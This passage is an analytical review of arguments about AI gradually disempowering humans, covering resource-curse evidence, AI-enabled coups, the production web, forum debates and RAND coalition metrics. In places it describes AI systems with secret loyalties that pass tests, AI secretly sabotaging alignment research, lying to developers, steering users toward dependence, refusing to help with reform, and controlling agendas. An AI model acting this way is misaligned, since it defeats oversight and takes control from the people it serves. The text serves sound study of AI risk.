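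A government can change a model's behaviour with its own instructions or extra training, so the developer's defaults matter most where officials lack the skill or authority to do this. Open-weight models give governments more independence, and one capable country could adapt a model for its neighbours. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three limits to this: a few suppliers still control the chips, officials tend to buy whatever comes with contracts and support, and someone still has to decide whose values a shared model should follow.

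A large buyer such as the US government can drop a supplier, as it did with Claude, because other American companies sell comparable models. A small country that could afford only one supplier would find it much harder to drop that supplier. In either case, the influence elected officials lose goes to the people who run AI companies, so this is one way power can become concentrated.

### What oil-rich states show

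Oil-rich states provide the best evidence of what happens when a government needs less tax from its citizens. According to the theory of the rentier state, a ruler who can sell oil keeps taxes low and spends the oil income on jobs and favours for supporters. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and the ruler has less reason to bargain with them.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews more than a decade of research and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. In data from 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a consistent negative effect on democracy. Other natural resources have no such consistent effect.

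Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this conclusion. Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries, which may differ in many ways besides their oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and less democracy. In a later version, published in 2011 with data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

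Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the effect of oil had changed. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at less than half the rate of other countries. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

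They attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the income went to rulers. A study covering two centuries would largely miss an effect that began so late. If oil had no effect for 175 years and then a steady effect for 30, an average that weighted every year equally would be about a seventh of the recent effect.

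Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries. Many of these countries became more democratic, but countries without oil became democratic faster. Looking only at oil states can't show how they would have developed without oil.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't settle the matter. Ross co-wrote the reanalysis, so his favourable review of it isn't independent. Many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, while most of the oil-rich countries that didn't are in the Middle East and North Africa. Some sceptics attribute the pattern to that region's particular history. But Russia, Angola and Malaysia also fit the pattern, which makes a purely regional explanation less convincing. Reverse causation is also unlikely to explain the pattern. Ross argues that companies explore less in badly governed countries,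 so bad government should reduce recorded oil wealth.

The evidence on existing democracies is much weaker. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms others. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. It has since saved much of its oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies avoided the damage.

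Autocracies also differ in how they treat people they don't need to tax. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, each has had a single ruler for most of the time since, and both later received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend generously on the public when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. If they are right, an autocrat whose AI systems could prevent any revolt would have less reason to be generous.

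### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the rentier argument to AI under the name "the intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI brought in the money instead, spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

This would matter even for jobs that people want humans to do. Most parents might prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer profits from an educated workforce would have less reason to pay for the school. Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that let those companies reinvest.

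They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on company profits supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI profits came to supply a share like oil's in many countries, that would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and it has a reason to educate workers because the oil will eventually run out or lose its value. A state with sufficiently capable AI would have neither that need nor that reason.

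But the comparison with oil gives only limited support to this prediction. The best-supported finding is that oil helps autocrats stay in power, and many of the countries that may earn most from AI are already democracies. On that evidence, AI revenue is more likely to prolong one-party rule in China than to end elections in the United States. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army, so their example shows only that a democracy can cope with depending somewhat less on its citizens' taxes.

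AI profits also currently go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, when Andersen and Ross find little sign of a resource curse. AI would more closely resemble oil after that period if governments began to live on taxes from AI companies or took ownership of them. Until then, the greater risk may be that governments come to depend on a few companies, which could bargain for favourable laws much as taxpayers once bargained for representation.

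Unlike the subjects of an oil-rich autocrat, citizens of a democracy could vote for redistribution. People who lost their wages would have a strong reason to do so, and a rapidly growing economy would leave more to redistribute. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a severe but unlikely outcome. He thinks AI could instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

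### Seizing power with AI

The intelligence curse could end democracy without anyone planning it, but a small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse such "AI-enabled coups". Coups have needed many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI could do their work, a few people might be enough to carry out a coup.

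They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when the orders are illegal. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and gain a large advantage in planning, weapons or hacking. Or someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty to one person. The models would behave normally in tests and for ordinary users, but serve that person when it mattered. Because models increasingly help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

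Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were not a secret loyalty in this sense, because users could see them and nobody has shown that xAI intended them. A deliberate secret loyalty would be much harder to find.

A plot is far easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a one in ten chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if they need 50 people and 59% (0.9⁵) if they need only five. Real conspirators choose people they trust, which raises both figures, but the smaller plot is still much more likely to stay secret.

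A coup and a slow loss of citizens' influence require different protections. Independent inspection of models, and military AI that refuses illegal orders, would make a coup harder but would not stop an elected government from lawfully cutting school budgets because it no longer needed skilled workers. The slow loss of influence could also make a coup easier, since a government that had already replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI would have few people left who could refuse its orders.

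### Whether leaders would keep their power

Both routes could leave most people powerless while a few leaders kept control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that governments might stop serving citizens who no longer contribute to the economy. But he doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too, if AI systems did what these leaders wanted. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people control them. Honest AI advisers could warn those people that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to make a deal with each other to prevent it.

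In a reply to the post, Kulveit questions whether formal power would remain real power. British officials still do many things in the King's name, including collecting taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in what their customs collectors charged and could spend the proceeds, while today's king can do neither. Kulveit thinks the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

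He therefore thinks it is essential to ask whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the institution as a whole, officials might approve decisions that no person had really made. If they served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the state to resist.

Davidson asks why AI systems would come to serve an institution rather than the people who run it, and why those people wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. A system that did serve the state might also pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

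Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through takeovers and then prudent surrenders, not through gradual administrative change. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne after another struggle with Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to monarchs who resisted, including Louis XVI in France. The commenter adds that persuasion played some part, because kings and aristocrats read brilliant commoners who argued for more popular government.

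The monarchy shows that an office can survive for centuries after losing most of its power. But the kings lost that power to Parliament and eventually to voters, who can still change what the tax office does, so the example doesn't show that humans could lose power altogether. AI systems that followed the law against a president's wishes would be a useful restraint as long as people could still change the law. Kulveit's argument requires that legislators no longer understand the system well enough to change it, or depend on it too heavily to try.

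## How the losses could combine, and whether anyone would stay in charge

People who lost influence over only one of the economy, culture and the state could use the other two to win it back. Workers who lost their wages could vote for taxes on AI companies, and customers could boycott a company that lobbied against those taxes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work for long, because the three systems affect one another so strongly that a loss in one would tend to weaken people's position in the others.

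### How a loss could spread

Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between systems can serve any purpose. A government can tax companies to protect workers, but those companies can pay for campaigns against the tax. If AI-run companies held most of the wealth, their lobbying and advertising could push policy further and further from what voters wanted.

A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. An income paid out of taxes on AI would replace lost wages, but people would come to rely on the state just as the state stopped relying on them. Davidson suggests that the state could instead give everyone a one-time stock of investments and require them by law to live off the returns, so that nobody's income would depend on each year's budget. Courts would still have to protect the investments, but a government would probably find it harder to confiscate property from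 every voter than to trim a payment.

Finally, the same incentives act on every system. A company, a ministry and a film studio can all save money by giving work to AI. This would cause losses in several systems at once even if they didn't affect one another.

*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper, treats culture as the starting point, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It describes a loop from culture to politics, regulation, AI adoption and back to culture. For a rule that a person must review every refused loan, the loop might run like this:

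1. People get most of their news and entertainment from AI systems and come to see human review as slow and old-fashioned.
2. Fewer voters care about the rule, so politicians stop defending it.
3. The legislature repeals it.
4. Banks replace their loan officers with AI.
5. People deal with AI in one more part of their lives, human review seems stranger still, and the next rule is easier to repeal.

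The persuasion experiments give the first step some support, although much of the effect they measured faded within a month. The fourth step looks weak so far, since there is little evidence that AI has reduced employment or pay overall. *Memetic Capture* argues that the loop is not speculative, because recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Its only source for this is from 2014, too early to have measured most of the disputed effects.

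Losses that reinforce one another can level off or keep growing. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over culture, on some agreed scale, and 80% of each loss carries over from culture to politics, from politics to the economy, and from the economy back to culture. The first trip around the loop adds 0.8³ = 51% of the original loss, the next adds about half of that, and the total loss of influence over culture levels off at 10/(1 − 0.512), or about 20 points. If 110% carried over at each step, every trip would add about a third more than the last, until people had no influence left. Nobody has measured these percentages, so someone could accept that the losses reinforce one another and still expect them to level off.

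*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account set around 2049, gives one reason why governments might fail to interrupt such a loop. In its scenario, officials keep rushing emergency aid to visibly collapsing industries, and nobody deals with the slower fall in people's share of the economy. But governments do sometimes act on slow harms. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of lead in food, which American regulators control even though it damages people's health too gradually for any one consumer to notice.

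### The production web

Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell worry that regulating AI companies could be much harder than regulating food. They tell a story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. Critch told an earlier version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post about ways humanity could die out with no single person or AI system responsible.

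The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions and soon does most of their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Life improves in almost every country, and many people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other, because a human negotiator would slow them down. Eventually companies in mining, construction, power, transport and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need.

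These companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies do, and even board members can't tell whether they are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the companies for basic needs. Shutting them down would cause decades of hardship and perhaps famine, but if they kept running, they would use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

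The companies in the story hand over control because automation makes them faster, and people can't agree when to stop. No AI system plans to harm anyone, but once the web can run without human workers or customers, its members have no commercial reason to look after either.

Critch and Russell's real example of harm without a culprit is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, so the crash is evidence that automated systems can go wrong together, but not that people can't stop them. Critch and Russell illustrate dependence with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

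In the discussion of Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked what happens to the shareholders. An automated company can trade with other automated companies and still pay its profits to its owners, who can spend them on food and clean water. If the company stops paying, its AI chief executive is no longer doing what the owners want, so Critch's story is about misaligned AI after all.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the board holds regular meetings with the AI chief executive to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board drops them, though it wishes every other board would keep theirs. Each decision the AI makes afterwards may be only slightly off, but small errors can accumulate. Critch notes that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while 1 stays 1.

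That calculation assumes errors multiply and nobody corrects them. If the board corrected the system after every thousand decisions, its alignment would fall only to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the original level before each correction. The story therefore depends on boards giving up even occasional checks. Christiano would call an AI system misaligned if it kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted. Critch would call it imperfectly aligned, so part of their disagreement is about what "misaligned" means.

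### Whether careful owners would lose

In the production web story, companies that insist on keeping human workers quickly fall behind. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, gives a numerical example in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. One company employs a person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for another $5,000. Its competitor spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers, undercuts the first company and drives it out of business. This explains well why the employee would lose a job, but the competitor's owner could still be a person who keeps all its profits.

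Owners could still lose ground if they spent their profits while others reinvested everything. Christiano considers someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, their share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller still:

remaining share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

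Someone who spent more and saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share, but would also be about 100 times richer than when they started. Competition over saving could therefore severely disempower people relative to others without disempowering them in absolute terms, provided that their property remained safe and the price of essentials such as land didn't rise faster than their wealth.

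David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the competition would be harsher than this. He imagines two teams of people and AI systems, where the team with more power at the end of each week survives. One team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. Krueger expects the first team to survive, with its people no longer in power.

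Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the second team's AI could seek power in the same way and let the people decide later how to use it. Keeping people alive would also be cheap, since food for everyone costs about 1% of world output. Another commenter objected that living as comfortably as today costs far more than food. That is true, but if output grew a hundredfold, maintaining today's standard of living would cost about 1% of it.

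Greenblatt accepts that caution could put a developer at a large disadvantage if developers hadn't yet learned to align their AI. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be ahead, by anything up to three months, and the winner takes everything. The careful company pauses for a month to work on alignment, so it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance. If the alignment work succeeds half the time, the company's chance of winning with aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with a 1/2 chance of winning if it hadn't paused.

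Much depends on whether being careful sets the company back once or repeatedly. A company that lost 10% of its relative position once would keep 90%, while one that lost 2% a year would have about 36% left after 50 years. Greenblatt expects a single loss, because aligned AI would then help to align its successors. Krueger expects repeated losses, because proving that each new system is trustworthy would stay expensive and less careful competitors would skip the proof. Neither has data from AI systems capable of running a company alone, and Krueger's conclusion also depends on the weaker team being destroyed rather than just earning less.

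### Whether aligned AI would keep someone in charge

Davidson thinks that every convincing version of gradual disempowerment either depends on misaligned AI or leaves power with a few humans. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper.

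Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, came to similar conclusions. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong post, says both think the problem is real but not an existential threat by itself. Greenblatt mainly argues that powerful people would ask their AI advisers where a plan was leading. If an honest adviser told shareholders that a new structure would cost them control of their company, they would vote against it out of self-interest, without needing an agreement with anyone else.

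Roger names three conditions that together would make many of the feared loops less likely:

- AI systems don't lie egregiously to the people who made them.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before people are confident that they are aligned.
- Countries avoid a war that could destroy humanity.

He thinks these conditions could fail. He puts the chance that AI capable of replacing people would secretly work against its developers at perhaps 20%, and the chance that it would lie seriously even without such plotting at perhaps 10%. Together these give about a 28% chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) that the first condition fails. Roger agrees that the loops would make a failed condition hard to restore, but he doesn't think they explain how the failure would begin.

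One of the paper's authors replied that laws against AI ownership might not matter much if competition led people to hand decisions to AI systems anyway. Much of the harm from unethical businesses comes from ruthless optimisation rather than outright lies. A chief executive who found that the company was doing harm could close the department responsible, but competitors would keep doing the same thing.

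Kulveit disagrees with Greenblatt about whose goals AI systems would follow. Greenblatt expects people with power to insist on AI that represents them personally. Kulveit thinks AI may serve institutions instead, as leaders often do. An AI system trained to protect an institution could block the changes its leaders needed. Kulveit imagines asking such a system how to avoid disempowerment. The system replies that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't help with anything so destabilising because other AI systems are monitoring it, and that it could offer mental health advice instead.

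Current AI systems fit neither picture neatly. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to help users within limits the companies set, so the models don't serve users alone. But those limits come from people who can change them. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions suggest that a model may also defer to its owner without being told to, which would concentrate power in the owner rather than in an institution.

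Honest advice also helps only if people want it. Davidson makes the best case he can against his own position. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and developers stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings, partly because the warnings make the developers look bad. Eventually even the developers' executives have no honest adviser. Claude users approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs at above-average rates, which makes the first part plausible. The last part is harder to believe, because an executive has strong reasons to want accurate advice and could have a model trained privately to give it. Davidson finds the story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but still doesn't consider it a major risk.

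AI advisers could also make people more dependent on them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI system's message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Use raises ε, disuse lowers it, and the AI's own messages also affect it. If ε is 0.2, the AI directs one action in five. If it uses that influence to encourage more reliance, it might later direct four in five. An AI that sought power would therefore have a reason to give useful advice now to gain more control later.

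The model leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who sees a suggested detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. A president with several competing advisers would do this often, so the model probably describes an ordinary user with one assistant better than it describes a national leader. The model also shows that honesty alone isn't enough for Greenblatt's argument, because an adviser could make only true statements and still choose the ones most likely to bring the user back.

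Leaders might also understand a warning and ignore it. Krueger expects leaders who put their immediate political survival first to beat those who worry about who will be in charge in twenty years. In the discussion of Critch's post, Carl Shulman argued that the wish to survive would be reason enough for leaders to act. On his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of world output, so a few governments could force everyone else to slow down. These governments have invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction, and have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

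Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competition between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system. Other commenters compare the problem to climate change, where governments have done less than scientists recommend despite decades of detailed warnings. Nuclear war would kill the leaders who started it within hours, while most of the harm from climate change falls on other people later. In its early stages, gradual disempowerment seems closer to climate change, because leaders would still be gaining from automation. It would become more like nuclear war only if leaders could see that their own power or lives were at risk while they were still able to act.

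Finally, the two sides disagree about how long AI could stay partly aligned. Davidson thinks it would not stay that way for long. If millions of AIs doing research were even moderately willing to help, they would probably finish aligning AI in the years that gradual disempowerment would take. If they were unwilling, they would secretly sabotage the work, which is part of the usual AI takeover scenario. A commenter trying to reconstruct Kulveit's view suggests that alignment may instead improve slowly, with some flaws appearing only after decades, and that AI may remain worse at understanding slow social problems than at work that companies pay for.

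The case for all humans losing power is weakest if AI systems reliably serve particular people and tell them the truth. The more likely danger is then that power becomes concentrated in a few people, which most others might not find much better. If alignment stays incomplete, competition gives owners a reason to rely on systems they can't fully trust, and Davidson thinks this version of the argument is worth taking seriously. Since developers still often fail to get the behaviour they want, the paper's assumption of well-aligned AI may matter less than the debate about it suggests.

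### Resistance

Both sides mostly discuss what owners and officials would do. Jedlička thinks this neglects everybody else. In his view, new technology makes new things possible, but people still decide whether to pursue them, and their beliefs about where that would lead can change what happens. Rumours that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction of disempowerment could instead prevent the outcome by alarming people enough to resist.

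Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of advanced AI that they can redirect or stop its development, possibly before the AI exists. He also thinks that because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, they may organise more effectively than the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812.

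Jedlička also expects AI to have supporters. Employees of AI companies, businesses that depend on those companies and people attached to AI companions could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence. Political conflict could therefore speed up automation as well as slow it down, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. His argument suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would usually succeed.

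The opposition he describes includes hunger strikes by people who want AI companies to stop developing more powerful models, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and industrial action in creative work. He concedes that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Employees have also stalled some automation projects by declining to help build their own replacements, and Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations. Yet use of AI has kept growing, and so far resistance has changed how people use it in particular places more than how much they use it overall.

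Some of the firmest government rules, including China's rules for chatbots and the US government's contract clause, mostly concern what models output and do little to limit how much human work AI replaces. A government could enforce such rules strictly while automating its own offices as fast as possible.

In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood writers in the Writers Guild of America won contract terms that limit how studios can use AI. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the same strike would cost a studio very little. Strikes and mass refusals to cooperate are therefore most powerful early on, but at that stage fewer people have lost enough to join them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a later revolt, though Jedlička criticises them for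 taking this for granted.

Differences between countries are another reason to doubt a single worldwide decline. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's stronger worker protections could soften the loss of jobs, and that the Chinese Communist Party's grip on society and the economy lets it control the spread of AI more tightly. A country that kept people in charge could set an example for others and preserve human expertise.

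Kulveit and colleagues regard restrictions on AI as a stopgap, partly because a cautious country could fall behind. If its economy grew by 5% a year while its rivals' economies grew by 10%, after 20 years it would be more than two and a half times as large as before, but its size relative to theirs would have fallen to about 39% of what it was. This would seriously reduce the country's influence, but it could still govern itself. Many small countries remain independent beside far larger ones, although they often rely on alliances and on neighbours that respect their borders.

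Resistance could prevent a runaway decline without stopping automation. In the earlier example where 110% of each loss carried over, suppose voters blocked half of the effect of politics on the economy. A trip around the loop would then return 1.1 × 0.55 × 1.1 = 67% of the original loss instead of 133%, and the total would level off at about three times the initial loss. People would still lose much of their influence, but they would keep some.

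## How to measure lost agency, and what would make the loss permanent

Elections and job titles are poor guides to whether people's loss of influence is levelling off, because people could keep both while AI systems made more and more of the real decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, proposes looking at which combinations of people and AI systems can settle a decision.

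### Decisive coalitions

Their model comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Condorcet and Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever anyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a five-member committee that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10 ways to choose them. Four members can also pass a motion, but their coalition isn't minimal, because any three of them would be enough.

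Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and who belongs to those minimal coalitions. The table shows who is in the committee's minimal coalitions as AI systems take over its seats.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
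| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing one person with an AI removes six of the ten all-human coalitions of three, although four of the five members are still human. With two AI members, people hold a majority but can win on their own only if all three agree. With three AI members, people can't pass anything without an AI vote.

The count assumes that AI members vote independently, which they might not do if they ran on the same model. Two AI members that always voted together would need only one of the three people to join them. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the AI members would get what they wanted seven times out of eight, compared with 11 times out of 16 for one member of an all-human committee of the same size.

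Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose agency. The first is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain votes, as in the table. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change is visible only in their membership. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee abolished two seats and left that work to software, any two of the remaining three people could decide. The number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three and their size from three to two, but all their members would still be human. The third is AI agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options reach the people who vote.

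In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything, and nobody outside it can affect any outcome by voting. The coalition could be a group of AI systems or one human dictator, so the end state covers both gradual disempowerment and power concentration. It also covers a committee that requires unanimity, where the only decisive coalition is the whole committee, so a single coalition is a warning sign only if it leaves most people out.

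### Choosing the winner without a vote

Suppose three councillors have to decide what to build on an empty plot, and an AI system prepares their meetings.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Homes | Park | Car park |
| Tom | Park | Car park | Homes |
| Lena | Car park | Homes | Park |

Of three councillors, Priya and Lena prefer homes to a park, Priya and Tom prefer a park to a car park, and Tom and Lena prefer a car park to homes. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the council builds, two of the three councillors would prefer another.

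If the council votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left until last always wins. If it starts with homes and the park, homes win and then lose to the car park. If it starts with the park and the car park, the park wins and then loses to homes. The AI system can therefore choose the result by choosing the order. Councillors who noticed this could vote tactically, which would change which option wins under each order, but the result would still depend on the order.

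Such cycles are uncommon in small groups. If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%. Even without a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can change the outcome by leaving an option out, since nobody can vote for a plan they never see. For this reason, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes in an interview published by RAND.

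All the councillors are human, and any two of them can pass a motion, so the coalition counts would show no loss of agency. Moon and Boudreaux recommend separate tests of whether AI systems affect which alternatives people see. An auditor would need a record of the options the system considered and dropped.

### What the counts miss

People who keep their votes may use them to approve whatever an AI system recommends. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguishes trusting AI systems that could betray people from letting AI systems make decisions. A reader suggested adding "epistemic handoff", in which a president personally makes every decision but bases each one on an AI system's briefings. If three members of an all-human committee always followed the same assistant's advice, the assistant would decide every vote, but the table would still show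 ten human coalitions.

Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. But a low override rate is hard to interpret. A 2% rate could come from a reviewer who catches every mistake when 2% of recommendations are wrong, or from a tired reviewer who catches one mistake in five when 10% are wrong. Planting known errors would tell the two reviewers apart.

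The counts can also overstate a loss. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision. If an AI member of a committee voted the way a fair poll of local residents would turn out, the residents might have more influence than they had before it joined.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies. Each could be useful, but each could also mislead:

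| Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital | People may own the AI and receive the income |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending that no person supervises | A manager who approves everything makes a decision look human |
| Share of widely consumed culture made mainly by AI | People may have chosen it freely |
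| Complexity of legislation | Laws also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |
| How well elections and other democratic methods change outcomes | Governments often ignored voters before AI |

The societal indicators are better for spotting a broad trend, and the coalition metrics for showing who holds power. A falling labour share, for example, would look the same whether the income went to a few families or to AI systems that no one controlled.

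Any measure also needs a realistic starting point. A commenter on LessWrong notes that even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off an AI model today, they might be unable to force it to, because the law protects the company. Another replies that a large enough majority in Congress could change the law. An index that started from perfect popular control would count this long-standing limit on voters' power as damage done by AI.

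### What people would need to win influence back

Even an accurate index would measure only how much influence people had lost. To regain it, they would need the skill to do the work themselves and institutions with the authority to take it over. They would also need reliable information about what AI systems were doing, some leverage over whoever benefited from the existing arrangement, and a way to act together. Moon and Boudreaux call the ability to restore human decision-making "reversibility capacity", and recommend that organisations test it in advance.

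The evidence that AI makes experts worse at their jobs is still thin, but a profession that stopped recruiting would disappear on a fairly predictable schedule. If tax inspectors' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, half would be left after 20 years and none after 40. New inspectors could still learn from books, old case files or AI tutors, so recovery would probably be possible, but it would be slow and expensive.

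A court or ministry can take back a task more easily if it still has the legal power and staff to do so. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, another post on LessWrong, argues that AI systems might return decisions to people after a period in charge, so societies shouldn't dismantle human institutions in the meantime. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects pressure in the opposite direction. He told 80,000 Hours that once machines do better, people will consider it irresponsible to involve humans in important decisions.

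People also have to notice the problem while they can still act on it. Rising incomes could hide their loss of influence, and the reports that might reveal it could come from the AI systems they depend on. By the time they notice, protest might be too late, because strikes lose their force once AI can replace the strikers.

Coordination matters because a company or country that acted alone in returning work to people would bear the cost while its rivals kept the benefits. Boudreaux expects removing AI from many connected institutions to be expensive and complicated. Davidson is more optimistic, arguing that a slow process gives people time to understand it and that they could use powerful AI to help. He concludes that much of the work on the problem could wait. But in his own scenario, two countries might want their AI systems to verify that each was keeping an agreement, and they would face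 a serious obstacle because neither would let the other's unverified system inspect its secrets.

These conditions can partly make up for one another. Officials who had lost their expertise but still had authority over a trustworthy AI system could have it explain the work and train new staff. The loss is most likely to be permanent if no AI system follows people's instructions, or if AI systems obey only a few people who want to keep things as they are.

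### How long a regime could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could let rulers preserve an institution's goals for extremely long periods. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends the argument. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could:

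1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it;
2. give the AGI control of the police and army, or make all military and police AI obey it on constitutional questions;
3. store copies in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check whether newer systems still had the same goals.

Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later officials reinterpret the rules. In this arrangement, the original interpreter would always be available.

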